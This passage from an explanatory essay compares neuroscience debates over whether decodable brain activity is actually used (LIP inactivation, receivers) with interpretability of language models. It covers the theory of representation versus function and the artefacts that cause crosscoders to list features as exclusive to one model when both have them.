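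These results are harder to explain as an accident of layout, because the classifier never saw the response times or the ratings. But they are still correlations. If one area sent an accurate copy of its activity to a second area that had no influence on the decision, both areas would pass the test. Ritchie and colleagues concede that the studies they cite don't settle what the brain represents.

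*Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*, by Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), used a simpler test based on people's mistakes. Volunteers in a scanner judged which of three categories a shape belonged to. The researchers could decode the category from both the retinotopic cortex, which is laid out like a map of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), which responds to objects. If people's answers depend on a pattern, that pattern should be weaker when they answer incorrectly. This was true in the LOC, where the category could be decoded only on correct trials. In the retinotopic cortex, the pattern was no stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones.

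So a person's retinotopic cortex could contain the right answer while the person gave the wrong one. A classifier's success there is apparently a poor guide to what the person will do. The brain still relies on these early areas, since visual information passes through them on its way to the LOC. The LOC result also doesn't prove that answers depend on the LOC, which could be receiving the result of a decision made elsewhere. De-Wit and colleagues welcome the study as an advance on ordinary decoding, but they ask which part of the brain could combine signals from the whole LOC, as the classifier did.

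### Information needs a receiver

That question comes from a more general argument. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a transmitter sends a signal over a channel to a receiver. De-Wit and colleagues argue that neuroscientists have neglected the receiver. An experimenter who decodes brain activity is a receiver, but explaining the brain requires knowing what other parts of the brain can receive.

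They illustrate this with a thermostat, in which a temperature gauge sends current along a wire to a heater. One heater might run for as long as the current flows, another might switch on or off at each burst of current, and a third might respond only to the timing of the pulses. An engineer could measure the current perfectly and still not know how the heater would respond. Similarly, an encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key.

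An fMRI classifier often combines voxels from all of V1, but a neuron in the next area, V2, receives input from only a small part of it. The classifier may therefore rely on a weighted sum that nothing in V2 can compute.

Maps in the visual cortex provide another example. Neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring neurons, so an experimenter can tell where an object is from which part of the map is active. But it is unclear how the physical distance between two neurons could affect the rest of the brain. Some patients have normal-looking maps and very poor spatial perception. One of them, known as DF, is severely impaired at judging where objects are in relation to one another, although researchers can reconstruct the maps in her primary visual cortex. Her case shows that an experimenter can read a person's map even when that person cannot make the corresponding judgement.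 Because DF has brain damage, it doesn't show that healthy people make no use of the signals in these maps.

De-Wit and colleagues want researchers to find out which aspect of activity in one brain area drives activity in the next. Their best example is a study by van Kerkoerle and colleagues, who recorded from V1 and a later visual area, V4, at the same time. Signals going forward from V1 had a higher frequency than signals coming back from V4. Inducing high-frequency activity in V1 increased activity in V4, and low-frequency activity in V4 had the same effect on V1. Their standard is more demanding than the one Ritchie and colleagues propose, which a study can meet without identifying what receives the signal or intervening on anything.

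### Silencing the parietal cortex

Research on the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) became the best-known test of whether activity that predicts a decision also helps to produce it. In the classic experiment, a monkey watches moving dots, judges which way most of them are going, and reports its answer by looking towards one of two targets. While it watches, many LIP neurons steadily raise or lower their firing rate, and how quickly the rate changes depends on the strength of the motion. This is how a running total of the evidence should behave, so many neuroscientists concluded that LIP computes the decision or at least takes part in it.

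In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared LIP with MT, the area that responds to motion. They first measured each neuron's choice probability, which is the chance that the neuron fires more on a random trial where the monkey picks one answer than on a random trial where it sees identical motion but picks the other. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's activity doesn't help predict the choice.

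They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into one area or the other in two monkeys. To measure the effect, they fitted the monkeys' choices with the curve

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}},$$

where $P$ is the probability of choosing the target on one particular side and $x$ is the strength of motion towards it. The number $\beta$ is the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and $\alpha$ measures any bias towards one side.

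| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

For example, an unbiased monkey with a sensitivity of 2 would choose correctly 88% of the time when watching motion of strength 1. Losing 68.5% of that sensitivity would lower its accuracy to 65%, while losing 3.7% would lower it to 87%. Silencing LIP didn't produce a detectable bias either.

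The area whose activity predicted choices better was the one the monkeys could do without. The drug was clearly working, because electrodes confirmed that the neurons had fallen silent, and in a separate task where the monkeys could look at either target, they chose the one on the affected side less often. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals may come from elsewhere, for example as feedback from areas that do compute the decision. Pisupati, Chartarifsky and Churchland (2016) put the issue neatly in the title of their commentary, *Decision Activity in Parietal Cortex - Leader or Follower?*

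Another explanation is that LIP normally contributes, and other areas take over when it fails. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this, but performance didn't change consistently within or across sessions. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the affected side so that LIP in the other hemisphere would be less able to help, and again found no clear deficit. They acknowledged that a very fast takeover was still possible.

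In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did find a deficit. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers mapped the relevant neurons in each monkey beforehand and silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often.

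In most sessions, this bias had almost disappeared by 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The fourth monkey had a genetic treatment that let a different drug silence the neurons, and its bias depended mainly on the dose. To measure the fading within sessions, Jeurissen and colleagues used only sessions that began with a significant bias, which would exaggerate the fading somewhat. The decline from session to session doesn't depend on that selection.

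Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz and colleagues saw no effect, even early in their sessions, because their smaller injections left enough working neurons for the monkeys to adapt almost at once. One of Jeurissen and colleagues' own sessions fits this explanation. They usually injected about 20 microlitres of muscimol, but when they injected only 8, close to the 7.4 that Katz and colleagues had injected on average, behaviour didn't change. However, this was a single session, the fourth for a monkey whose bias was already shrinking. Katz and colleagues had also found that larger doses within their own range had no greater effect.

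The task also seems to matter. Katz and colleagues had placed a target, but not the moving pattern, in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons cover, and they noted that they had not tested placing the pattern there. A later experiment at the University of Chicago found that inactivating LIP impaired decisions about visual patterns. According to Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions also plays crucial role in decision making*, the 2016 study differed in examining only LIP's role in planning eye movements.

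The superior colliculus, a structure deeper in the brain that helps control eye movements, is now also a candidate for LIP's receiver. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced part of it and found that activity in LIP built up more slowly and reached a higher level before the monkey committed to a choice. This suggests that the mechanism that ends the decision is downstream of LIP and responds to the level of LIP's activity.

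On balance, LIP probably does contribute to these decisions, and monkeys can learn to manage without much of it. Jeurissen and colleagues put it as "causation does not imply necessity". They also point out that a behavioral effect from silencing an area can mislead, because silencing it may disrupt another area that the decision depends on. These points don't justify inferring use from correlation. LIP's activity was much the better predictor of choices, yet it took several rounds of inactivation experiments to establish that the area made any difference.

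Some signals that predict choices seem not to influence them. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) recorded local field potentials, which are electrical signals from whole populations of neurons, in monkeys' visual areas MT and V4. Muscimol stops the neurons there from firing and impairs performance, but local field potentials persist, probably because they partly reflect input from other areas. Before the drug, both fast signals (70 to 150 cycles a second) and slower ones (30 to 70) predicted the monkeys' choices slightly better than chance. Afterwards, the choice probability of the fast signals fell from 0.521 to 0.501, while that of the slower signals barely changed, from 0.526 to 0.521. The silenced neurons could not pass anything on, so the slower signals predicted choices that they could not have influenced from MT or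 V4.

A classifier trained on the fast signals could also still identify the stimulus, with an accuracy in V4 of 62.6% before the drug and 61.6% after. So an experimenter could decode what the monkey was looking at from tissue that had stopped sending signals to the rest of the brain.

### What decoding does establish

None of the critics wants to give up decoding. Reliable decoding shows that an area contains information about the stimulus and, if the classifier is linear, that a simple weighted sum can extract it. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes this as information in a format that the decoder can exploit. To say that the area represents the information is also to claim, as *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) explains, that the information serves to inform the areas that receive the signals.

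For some purposes, it is enough to know that information is present in a brain area. Harrison and Tong could decode a pattern from V1 for some time after volunteers had stopped looking at it and were holding it in memory. Any theory of visual memory has to explain how that information got there, whether or not V1 uses it. Decoding can also test a theory as a whole, as *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* argues, although success doesn't show which parts of the theory are responsible.

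In other cases the experimenter is the intended receiver. A doctor who wants to know whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, or an engineer who wants to move a robotic arm with brain signals, can use any pattern that works. De-Wit and colleagues don't object to this. A safety team that monitors a language model might be in the same position. If a feature reliably activates before the model does something dangerous, it is useful as an alarm even if it doesn't help cause the behaviour. But the alarm might become unreliable when the model or its inputs change, and a team that doesn't know why it works won't know when to expect that.

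Decoding is strongest as evidence of use when researchers also know which component receives the signal and the decoded values match the subject's errors as well as its successes. Even then, they need an intervention to rule out the possibility that the subject uses a different signal carrying the same information.

### How far the analogy holds for dictionary features

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats probes in AI models like neuroscientists' decoding models, and repeats the main criticism of them, that the decoded information may have no causal connection to what the system does. Dictionary features are open to the same criticism for a slightly different reason. A dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations, not to predict behaviour, so it can include a direction that accounts for much of the activity even if the rest of the model doesn't use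 it.

A researcher who trains a classifier chooses the distinction in advance, and the classifier will use even a faint trace of it. A dictionary has a limited number of features, so a faint trace is less likely to get one. But a strong signal can also go unused, as in LIP, which is a reason not to rank features by how well they track a behaviour.

The argument about receivers changes more. Nobody knows exactly which signals one brain area takes from another, and fMRI measures blood oxygen instead of the signals themselves. In a language model, the activations are the very numbers that later layers work with, and each of those layers starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. Linear readability, which was the weak point in the argument for the dictum, is therefore a much better guide to what a model *could* use. Whether it does depends on the weights. If a component reads the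 stream $r$ through weights $w$, then adding an amount $\alpha$ of a feature with direction $d$ gives

$$w\cdot(r+\alpha d) = w\cdot r+\alpha\,(w\cdot d).$$

If $w\cdot d$ is zero, a probe could still read the feature perfectly, but the component receives the same input as before, apart from any rescaling of the whole stream.

Crosscoders raise a problem that the brain studies do not really have. A standard crosscoder computes its values from both models' activations together, but neither model receives the other's activations. Those values are therefore available only to the researcher, which makes the experimenter the only possible receiver, in the terms of de-Wit and colleagues.

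The greatest difference is how easily researchers can intervene. Muscimol silences everything within a few millimetres, wears off over hours, and may not reach all the neurons that matter. In a language model, a researcher can record every activation and weight, remove a single feature, and rerun the same prompt from exactly the same state. If the weights are fixed and each prompt starts afresh, the model can't learn to compensate for the intervention over several hundred trials, as the monkeys did, though its later layers may compensate within a single run. Neuroscientists often settled for correlations because the decisive experiment was difficult or impossible, which is rarely the case with language models.

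Even the tests that take less work can be applied to AI models. GPT-OSS does not refuse every request for copyrighted text, so researchers could test its copyright feature the way Williams and colleagues tested the visual cortex. If the feature is just as active on requests the model fulfils as on those it refuses, it probably represents the topic, and something else determines whether the model refuses.

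All of these experiments examine one brain at a time. They are evidence about whether a system uses the information it contains, but not about whether two systems that contain different information must behave differently.

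## The mathematical case that representation and function can vary separately

Researchers can calculate exactly how much two very simple networks can differ internally while behaving identically, and how much their behavior can differ when their internals match. They usually study the two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input $x$ by one table of weights to get hidden values, $h = W_1x$, then multiplies those by a second table to get its output, $W_2h$. The hidden values are the network's representation, and the overall rule from inputs to outputs, $W_2W_1$, is its function.

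### Four networks to check by hand

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each network outputs a single number.

| Network | Hidden values | Readout weights | Output | Hidden values for input (3, 2) | Output for input (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 0) | $x_1$ | (3, 2) | 3 |
| 2 | $(x_1, x_2)$ | (0, 1) | $x_2$ | (3, 2) | 2 |
| 3 | $(x_1, 5x_2)$ | (1, 0) | $x_1$ | (3, 10) | 3 |
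| 4 | $(x_1, 0)$ | (1, 0) | $x_1$ | (3, 0) | 3 |

Networks 1 and 2 have the same hidden values for every input, so no comparison of their hidden layers could distinguish them. They differ only in their readouts, which make them compute different functions. Networks 1 and 3 always give the same output, even though one of their hidden values differs by a factor of five, because the readout weight on that value is zero.

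A crosscoder might well detect the difference between networks 1 and 3. If $x_2$ had its own feature, that feature's two directions would have lengths 1 and 5, giving a relative norm of 5/6, or about 0.83, which is above the 0.7 cutoff for exclusive features. With a factor of 20 instead of 5, the relative norm would also exceed the stricter cutoff of 0.95.

Network 4 is the clearest case because it actually has no representation of $x_2$. A researcher who listed $x_2$ as exclusive to network 1 would be correct, but would still find no difference in behaviour between the two networks.

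There is a general recipe for making such pairs. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, meaning one whose effect another matrix, $Q^{-1}$, can undo. Apply $Q$ to the hidden values and $Q^{-1}$ to the readout:

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)\,x = W_2W_1\,x.$$

The hidden values change from $h$ to $Qh$, and the output stays the same. Network 3 is network 1 with a $Q$ that multiplies the second value by five. Another choice of $Q$ turns network 1's hidden values into $(x_1+x_2,\ x_2)$ and its readout into $(1, -1)$, so the output is $(x_1+x_2)-x_2 = x_1$. The readout weight on the second hidden value serves only to cancel the $x_2$ in the first. Deleting the second hidden value would change the output to $x_1+x_2$, even though the intact network's output never depends on $x_2$.

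Crosscoders can handle much of this, because they let a shared feature have direction $d$ in one network and $Qd$ in the other. The feature will look exclusive to one network only if $Q$ stretches or shrinks its direction a lot. Crosscoders have more trouble with unused information that only one network has, as with networks 1 and 4.

### How much freedom the hidden layer has

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every pair of weight tables that lets a two-layer linear network fit its training data as well as possible. They singled out three families of these pairs. In the table below, "size" means the sum of the squared entries.

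| Family | Extra requirement | Hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | Smallest overall rule $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Smallest total size of hidden values and readout weights | Fixed, apart from rotations and reflections |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | Smallest total size of both weight tables | Fixed, apart from rotations and reflections |

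"Almost arbitrary" is close to literally true. In one of their tasks, the network had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve this task perfectly and place the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. They call such representations task-agnostic, because the similarity between two items' representations depends on which of the many equally good sets of weights the network has. In a task-specific representation, the training data alone determine those similarities.

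Representation and function can also vary separately in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until its activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while it still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. The experiment did not preserve the network's exact scores, but other ways of changing the representation do, such as adding neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero.

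Common methods of comparing networks work poorly under these conditions. Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among solutions to the same task, and tested how well one network's hidden values predicted another's. Prediction accuracy depended mainly on which families the two networks belonged to, and much less on whether they computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted at the start of the drift soon stopped working, although the network's output had not changed.

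### Why noise in the weights matters

This freedom makes it puzzling that trained networks so often have representations that reflect their task. Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage of such representations that would explain this. Good performance on new data doesn't explain it, because task-agnostic networks can perform just as well. Tolerance of noisy inputs doesn't either, because the extra error from input noise depends only on the overall rule $W_2W_1$ and so doesn't constrain the hidden layer.

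Noise in the weights does constrain it. If every weight is slightly and randomly wrong, the expected error, with the noise suitably scaled, is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + c\right),$$

where $X$ contains the $P$ training inputs and $c$ is the same for every solution. The first term is the total size of the hidden values, whether or not they affect the output. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions make this error as small as possible, and their representations are task-specific.

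The four small networks show why. In networks 1, 3 and 4, the readout weight on the second hidden value should be zero. Suppose it is 0.1 instead. For the input (3, 2), this adds 0.2 to the output of network 1 and 1 to the output of network 3. It adds nothing to the output of network 4, which carries no unused information. A network that must tolerate errors in its own weights therefore works best if it carries only the information it uses. The useful values can't also shrink towards zero, because the readout weights would have to grow to compensate, and that would amplify any errors in the first layer.

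In the digit-recognition networks, adding neurons with no outgoing weights likewise made test error rise faster as Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights.

This result partly supports researchers who infer function from representation. In a network that tolerates weight noise well, a strong signal probably affects the output. Even networks 1 and 2 would become distinguishable, because the most robust version of each would keep only the number it outputs. Training methods that favour small weights push networks in this direction, so the result may well apply to real models to some extent. Braun and colleagues call it "an inductive bias rather than a general principle".

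Even where it does apply, it isn't enough to predict behaviour. A network that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $-x_1$ can have the same hidden values and both be as robust as possible. The representation would show which information each network uses, but not how. Similarly, two chat models could both rely on a feature for copyrighted material, one to refuse to reproduce it and the other to recite it.

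The "task" is also much broader for a language model, which learns to predict text on every subject. Llama's exclusive feature for hiking trails may exist because it helps predict text about hiking, though a safety team wouldn't care about that use. The penalty for keeping a faint feature is also small, because it grows with the square of the feature's size. An unused feature a tenth as large incurs only a hundredth of the penalty.

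### When matching representations guarantee matching function

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, January 2026) concludes that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. The sufficiency claim appears to contradict half of the argument above, and Networks 1 and 2 look like a counterexample to it because they have the same representation but different functions.

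The explanation is in the definitions. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the representations in two networks, $X$ the input and $Y$ the correct answer to some task. Almudévar and Ortega call the representations functionally similar for that task if neither contains any information about $Y$ that the other lacks:

$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1) = I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2) = 0.$$

They are representationally similar if the same holds with the whole input $X$ in place of $Y$. Representational similarity implies functional similarity. The answer to a task can be computed from the input, so two representations that contain the same information about the input must contain the same information about the answer. The reverse doesn't hold, because networks can solve a task equally well while discarding different irrelevant details, as networks 1 and 4 do.

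Under this definition, networks 1 and 2 are functionally similar, because a suitable readout could extract $x_1$ or $x_2$ from either. Almudévar and Ortega state that they assume perfect readouts and that the networks' actual predictions need not agree. Braun and colleagues define function as what each network computes with the readout it has. The two papers agree about the mathematics but differ over whether the readout is fixed or can be refitted.

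Almudévar and Ortega's practical test, called stitching, passes one network's hidden values through a small trained translator, called a stitcher, and feeds the result into the other network's later layers, which stay fixed. Stitching network 1 into network 2 does not reveal how they differ, because they differ only in their readouts and the test discards network 1's readout. The combination therefore outputs $x_2$, just as network 2 does.

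The papers also define "the same representation" differently. Braun and colleagues compare the similarities between inputs, which change when a network stretches one of its hidden values. Almudévar and Ortega measure the share of the variation in one representation that can be reproduced by translating the other, using the best translation of a permitted kind. They do this in both directions and take the lower score, which depends on the kind of translation permitted. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, networks 1 and 3 score 0.69 when only rotations and an overall rescaling are permitted, and 1, the maximum, when any linear translation is permitted. Networks 1 and 4 score 0.5 even when any linear translation is permitted, because one of them has discarded $x_2$ and no translation can recover it.

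Almudévar and Ortega's experiments covered 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also kept more than 95% of the accuracy when stitched. They did not test transformers or language models.

A fixed reader is the right assumption for predicting how two released models will behave, because their later layers will not change. The neuroscience argument about receivers leads to the same conclusion. A refitted reader is more relevant to what someone could make a model do with further training. If the DeepSeek model's activations already encode that a request concerns copyright, a little fine-tuning could probably teach it to refuse such requests, whether or not anything in the model uses that information today.

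### What carries over to language models

Researchers have invented dozens of measures of how similar two networks are. Representational measures compare the activations in a chosen layer, while functional measures compare the outputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey both kinds in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* and warn that one generally can't expect the two to correlate. Choosing a representational measure also involves a judgement about function. Some researchers want a measure to ignore any invertible linear change to the activations, because the next layer could undo it. Others object that training doesn't treat all such versions of a network alike, and that such a measure would count nearly all representations as equivalent when there are more neurons than inputs.

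If two models give different outputs for the same input, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, as it does in networks 1 and 2. When two language models behave differently, researchers can therefore expect to find a cause inside them, but it may not be in the layer on which the crosscoder was trained, and it may not take the form of an exclusive feature. Klabunde and colleagues add that models with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations. Agreement on one set of inputs may also mean only that those inputs were easy.

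A stronger result holds for the last layer of a language model. To choose the next token, the model multiplies its final activation vector by a vector for each possible token, which gives each token a score called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem about two models whose final vectors have the same number of dimensions, and whose final vectors and token vectors both use every dimension. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, an invertible linear map converts one model's final vectors into the other's. So if no such map exists, the models must give different probabilities on at least one input.

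But Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while no linear map relates their final vectors. They constructed such pairs by rearranging which tokens' vectors are neighbours, while keeping every input closest to the same token. As the token vectors get longer, both models give more and more probability to that token. They still rank the other tokens differently, but those tokens have so little probability that this barely affects the KL divergence. In one series of such pairs, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the similarity of the final vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.001.

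A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shows that models with similar logits must have similar final vectors. Similar probabilities guarantee this only very weakly. If neither model gives any token a probability below $\tau$, then

$$(\text{logit distance})^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\times \text{KL divergence}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 would then guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 2,300, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

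This matters in distillation, where developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". In an experiment with images, a student trained to minimise KL divergence lost concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher, while a student trained to match the teacher's logits kept them much better. So a feature could be missing from a student that gives nearly the same answers as its teacher. These theorems cover only the last layer. Researchers usually train crosscoders on earlier layers, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the theorems to those layers as an open problem.

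So a feature exclusive to one of two trained language models doesn't guarantee a difference in behaviour, nor does a complete match in one layer guarantee that the models behave alike. These theorems don't establish how common such cases are, or what share of the features on a crosscoder's list have no effect on behaviour. Braun and colleagues chose their elephant examples, and their analysis deliberately leaves out how a network would arrive at such weights.

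Training may avoid most of the solutions in which representations don't match. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies linear networks with any number of layers, placed between fixed layers that can differ between the two networks. By the same argument with an inserted matrix, almost all of the best solutions have representations that don't match. But stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps based on a few examples at a time, which roughly acts like a penalty on solutions where single examples would cause large adjustments. Inserting a matrix leaves the error unchanged but changes the penalty, and in the solutions with the lowest penalty, every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and scaling. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025),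 which first stated this theorem, reports two networks that became perfectly aligned in this way after training on differently transformed images of digits.

If language models behaved like this, an internal mismatch would be excellent evidence of a functional difference, because two networks that had learned the same function would have to match internally. But Ziyin and Chuang's proof suggests at least six ways in which the alignment can break down. It also requires the network's errors to be unrelated to its inputs, which is certainly false of a language model, since some texts are much harder to predict than others. Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge that the alignment measured so far between real models is rather weak.

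## Is the feature really missing from the other model?

Network 4 in the last section had no representation of $x_2$, which can be confirmed by reading its weights. For a language model, the usual evidence that a feature is missing is that a crosscoder gave it a direction of zero or nearly zero length in that model. But that length also depends on how the crosscoder was trained. When Minder and colleagues checked a standard crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they found that about two thirds of the features listed as exclusive to the chat model were also present, to a substantial degree, in the base model.

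### How the penalty makes features disappear

The original crosscoder has what researchers call an L1 penalty. Each active feature adds

$$\lambda f\left(\lVert d^{base}\rVert + \lVert d^{chat}\rVert\right)$$

to the quantity that training minimises, where $f$ is the feature's amount and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this can produce a zero-length direction for a concept that the model has.

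One way a crosscoder can wrongly treat a feature as missing from a model is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. Let the feature's amount be 1 and the penalty 0.8 per unit of length, and measure errors as squared distances. Training minimizes the sum of the error and the penalty. In the chat model, a direction of length 1 removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.8, so including it lowers the total. (A length of 0.6 lowers it further, because the penalty shortens every direction.) In the base model, a direction of length 0.3 would remove an error of only 0.09 and add a penalty of 0.24. Shorter directions would also add more penalty than the error they remove, so training reduces the length to zero. The crosscoder then lists the concept as exclusive to the chat model, although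 the base model has it at almost a third of the strength.

The other problem, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. Take a concept with an amount of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model, and set $\lambda$ to 1. The crosscoder can represent it in two ways:

| Dictionary | Penalty | Features active |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 | 1 |
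| One chat-only and one base-only feature | 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4 | 2 |

The two dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well and incur the same penalty, so the training objective doesn't favour the accurate one. Someone reading the chat model's list would see what looks like a new concept, and might never notice the same concept on the base model's list.

The same thing can happen when the models apply a concept in overlapping contexts. For example, both might represent apology with the same direction, which is active on emails and forum posts in the base model and on emails and refusals in the chat model. An accurate dictionary needs three features: a shared one for emails, a chat-only one for refusals and a base-only one for forum posts. But two features, one for all the chat model's apologies and one for all the base model's, incur the same penalty and use one fewer place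 in the dictionary.

### Latent scaling

To detect these false exclusives, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling ("latent" is their word for a feature). It takes the chat model's direction for a suspect feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{chat} - h^{base}(x_i)\right\rVert^2.$$

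They calculate $\beta_j^{chat}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations, and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{base}/\beta_j^{chat}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The comparison matters because directions within a model overlap, so $\beta_j^{base}$ is rarely zero even for a feature that only the chat model has.

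The best multiple has a simple formula:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d\cdot h_i)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i f_i^2}.$$

Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 and an amount of 2 on each of four words. If the chat model's activations extend 2 units along that direction on all four words, $\beta^{chat}$ is 16/16 = 1. If the base model's activations extend 2 units along it on one word and 0 units on the other three, $\beta^{base}$ is 4/16 = 0.25, and the ratio $\beta^{base}/\beta^{chat}$ is also 0.25. The ratio would be the same if the base model's activations extended 0.5 units along the direction on every word. So we can't tell from the ratio whether a concept is faint everywhere or at full strength in fewer contexts.

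It also doesn't reveal which artefact is to blame. For that, Minder and colleagues split the base model's activations into the part that the crosscoder rebuilds and the error that remains, and calculate a ratio for each. (For the error ratio, they leave the suspect feature out of the reconstruction, so that anything it explains counts as error.) After complete shrinkage, the missing concept should turn up in the error. After latent decoupling, it should turn up in the reconstruction, because other features have rebuilt it. In ideal cases, including the two examples above, the ratios would be:

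| Feature | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Truly chat-only | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0 | 1 |
| Correctly shared | 1 | 1 |

A feature counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cutoffs are fairly generous. A concept that the base model has at 15% of the chat model's strength would pass, so a "chat-specific" feature is much weaker in the base model but not necessarily absent.

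### What happened on Gemma

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of the two Gemma models. Each had 73,728 features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used their preferred method, BatchTopK, which selects the strongest features instead of applying a penalty.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |
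| Base-only features | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only features | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only features that failed the test | 2,132 | 1 |

Both artefacts were common in the L1 crosscoder. Some of its chat-only features had error ratios of about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features. It also had 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues found similar problems in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Minder and colleagues conclude that the penalty produces the three neat clusters in such crosscoders, and that the clusters are not a meaningful division.

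BatchTopK avoids most of this because it has no penalty that grows with a direction's length, so nothing in training pushes a useful direction to zero. Splitting a shared concept in two also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the limited number of active features where one would do. The results were similar for two sizes of Llama 3 and for models fine-tuned for reasoning and medical knowledge.

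The BatchTopK crosscoder's list of 133 features that chat training added to Gemma is reliable but far from complete. Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 BatchTopK features that leaned most towards the chat model with the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. Whatever threshold they set for the two ratios, more of the BatchTopK features fell below it. Some differences may also be hidden among the BatchTopK crosscoder's shared features, only 61% of which have closely matching directions in the two models, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder.

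Some features on the short list pass by a wider margin than others. One responds to personal questions, especially about the chatbot itself, and is more than three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?" Its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, close to the cutoff, so the base model probably has a good part of what the feature captures. Another feature, which is active just after the model has refused a request, has a ratio of only 0.06.

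The text used to train a crosscoder also affects how many chat-only features it finds. About 40% of these features are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A crosscoder trained on text without these markers would probably miss many of these features. Kissane and colleagues did not use Gemma's chat template, and Minder and colleagues suspect that this is one reason the Kissane crosscoder found fewer chat-only features.

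### The bias towards shared features

Crosscoders also miss real differences because they are biased toward shared features, which Jiralerspong and Bricken designed their reserved sections to counteract. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed that this bias also affects the exclusive features that do get into the dictionary. In their comparisons of Anthropic models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were active in contexts unrelated to each other.

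To find out why, they generated artificial activations from a known set of features. When the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 true features, exclusive features were active no more often than shared ones. When it had 1,024 places for 700 true features, the exclusive ones were active more often. They attribute this to competition for places. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but brings twice the benefit, so its net gain is twice as large. In a crowded dictionary, an exclusive feature therefore gets a place only if it is active more often, which can happen when it combines several unrelated concepts. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, dictionaries for real language models are always crowded, since even Anthropic's largest ones are far from capturing everything in a model.

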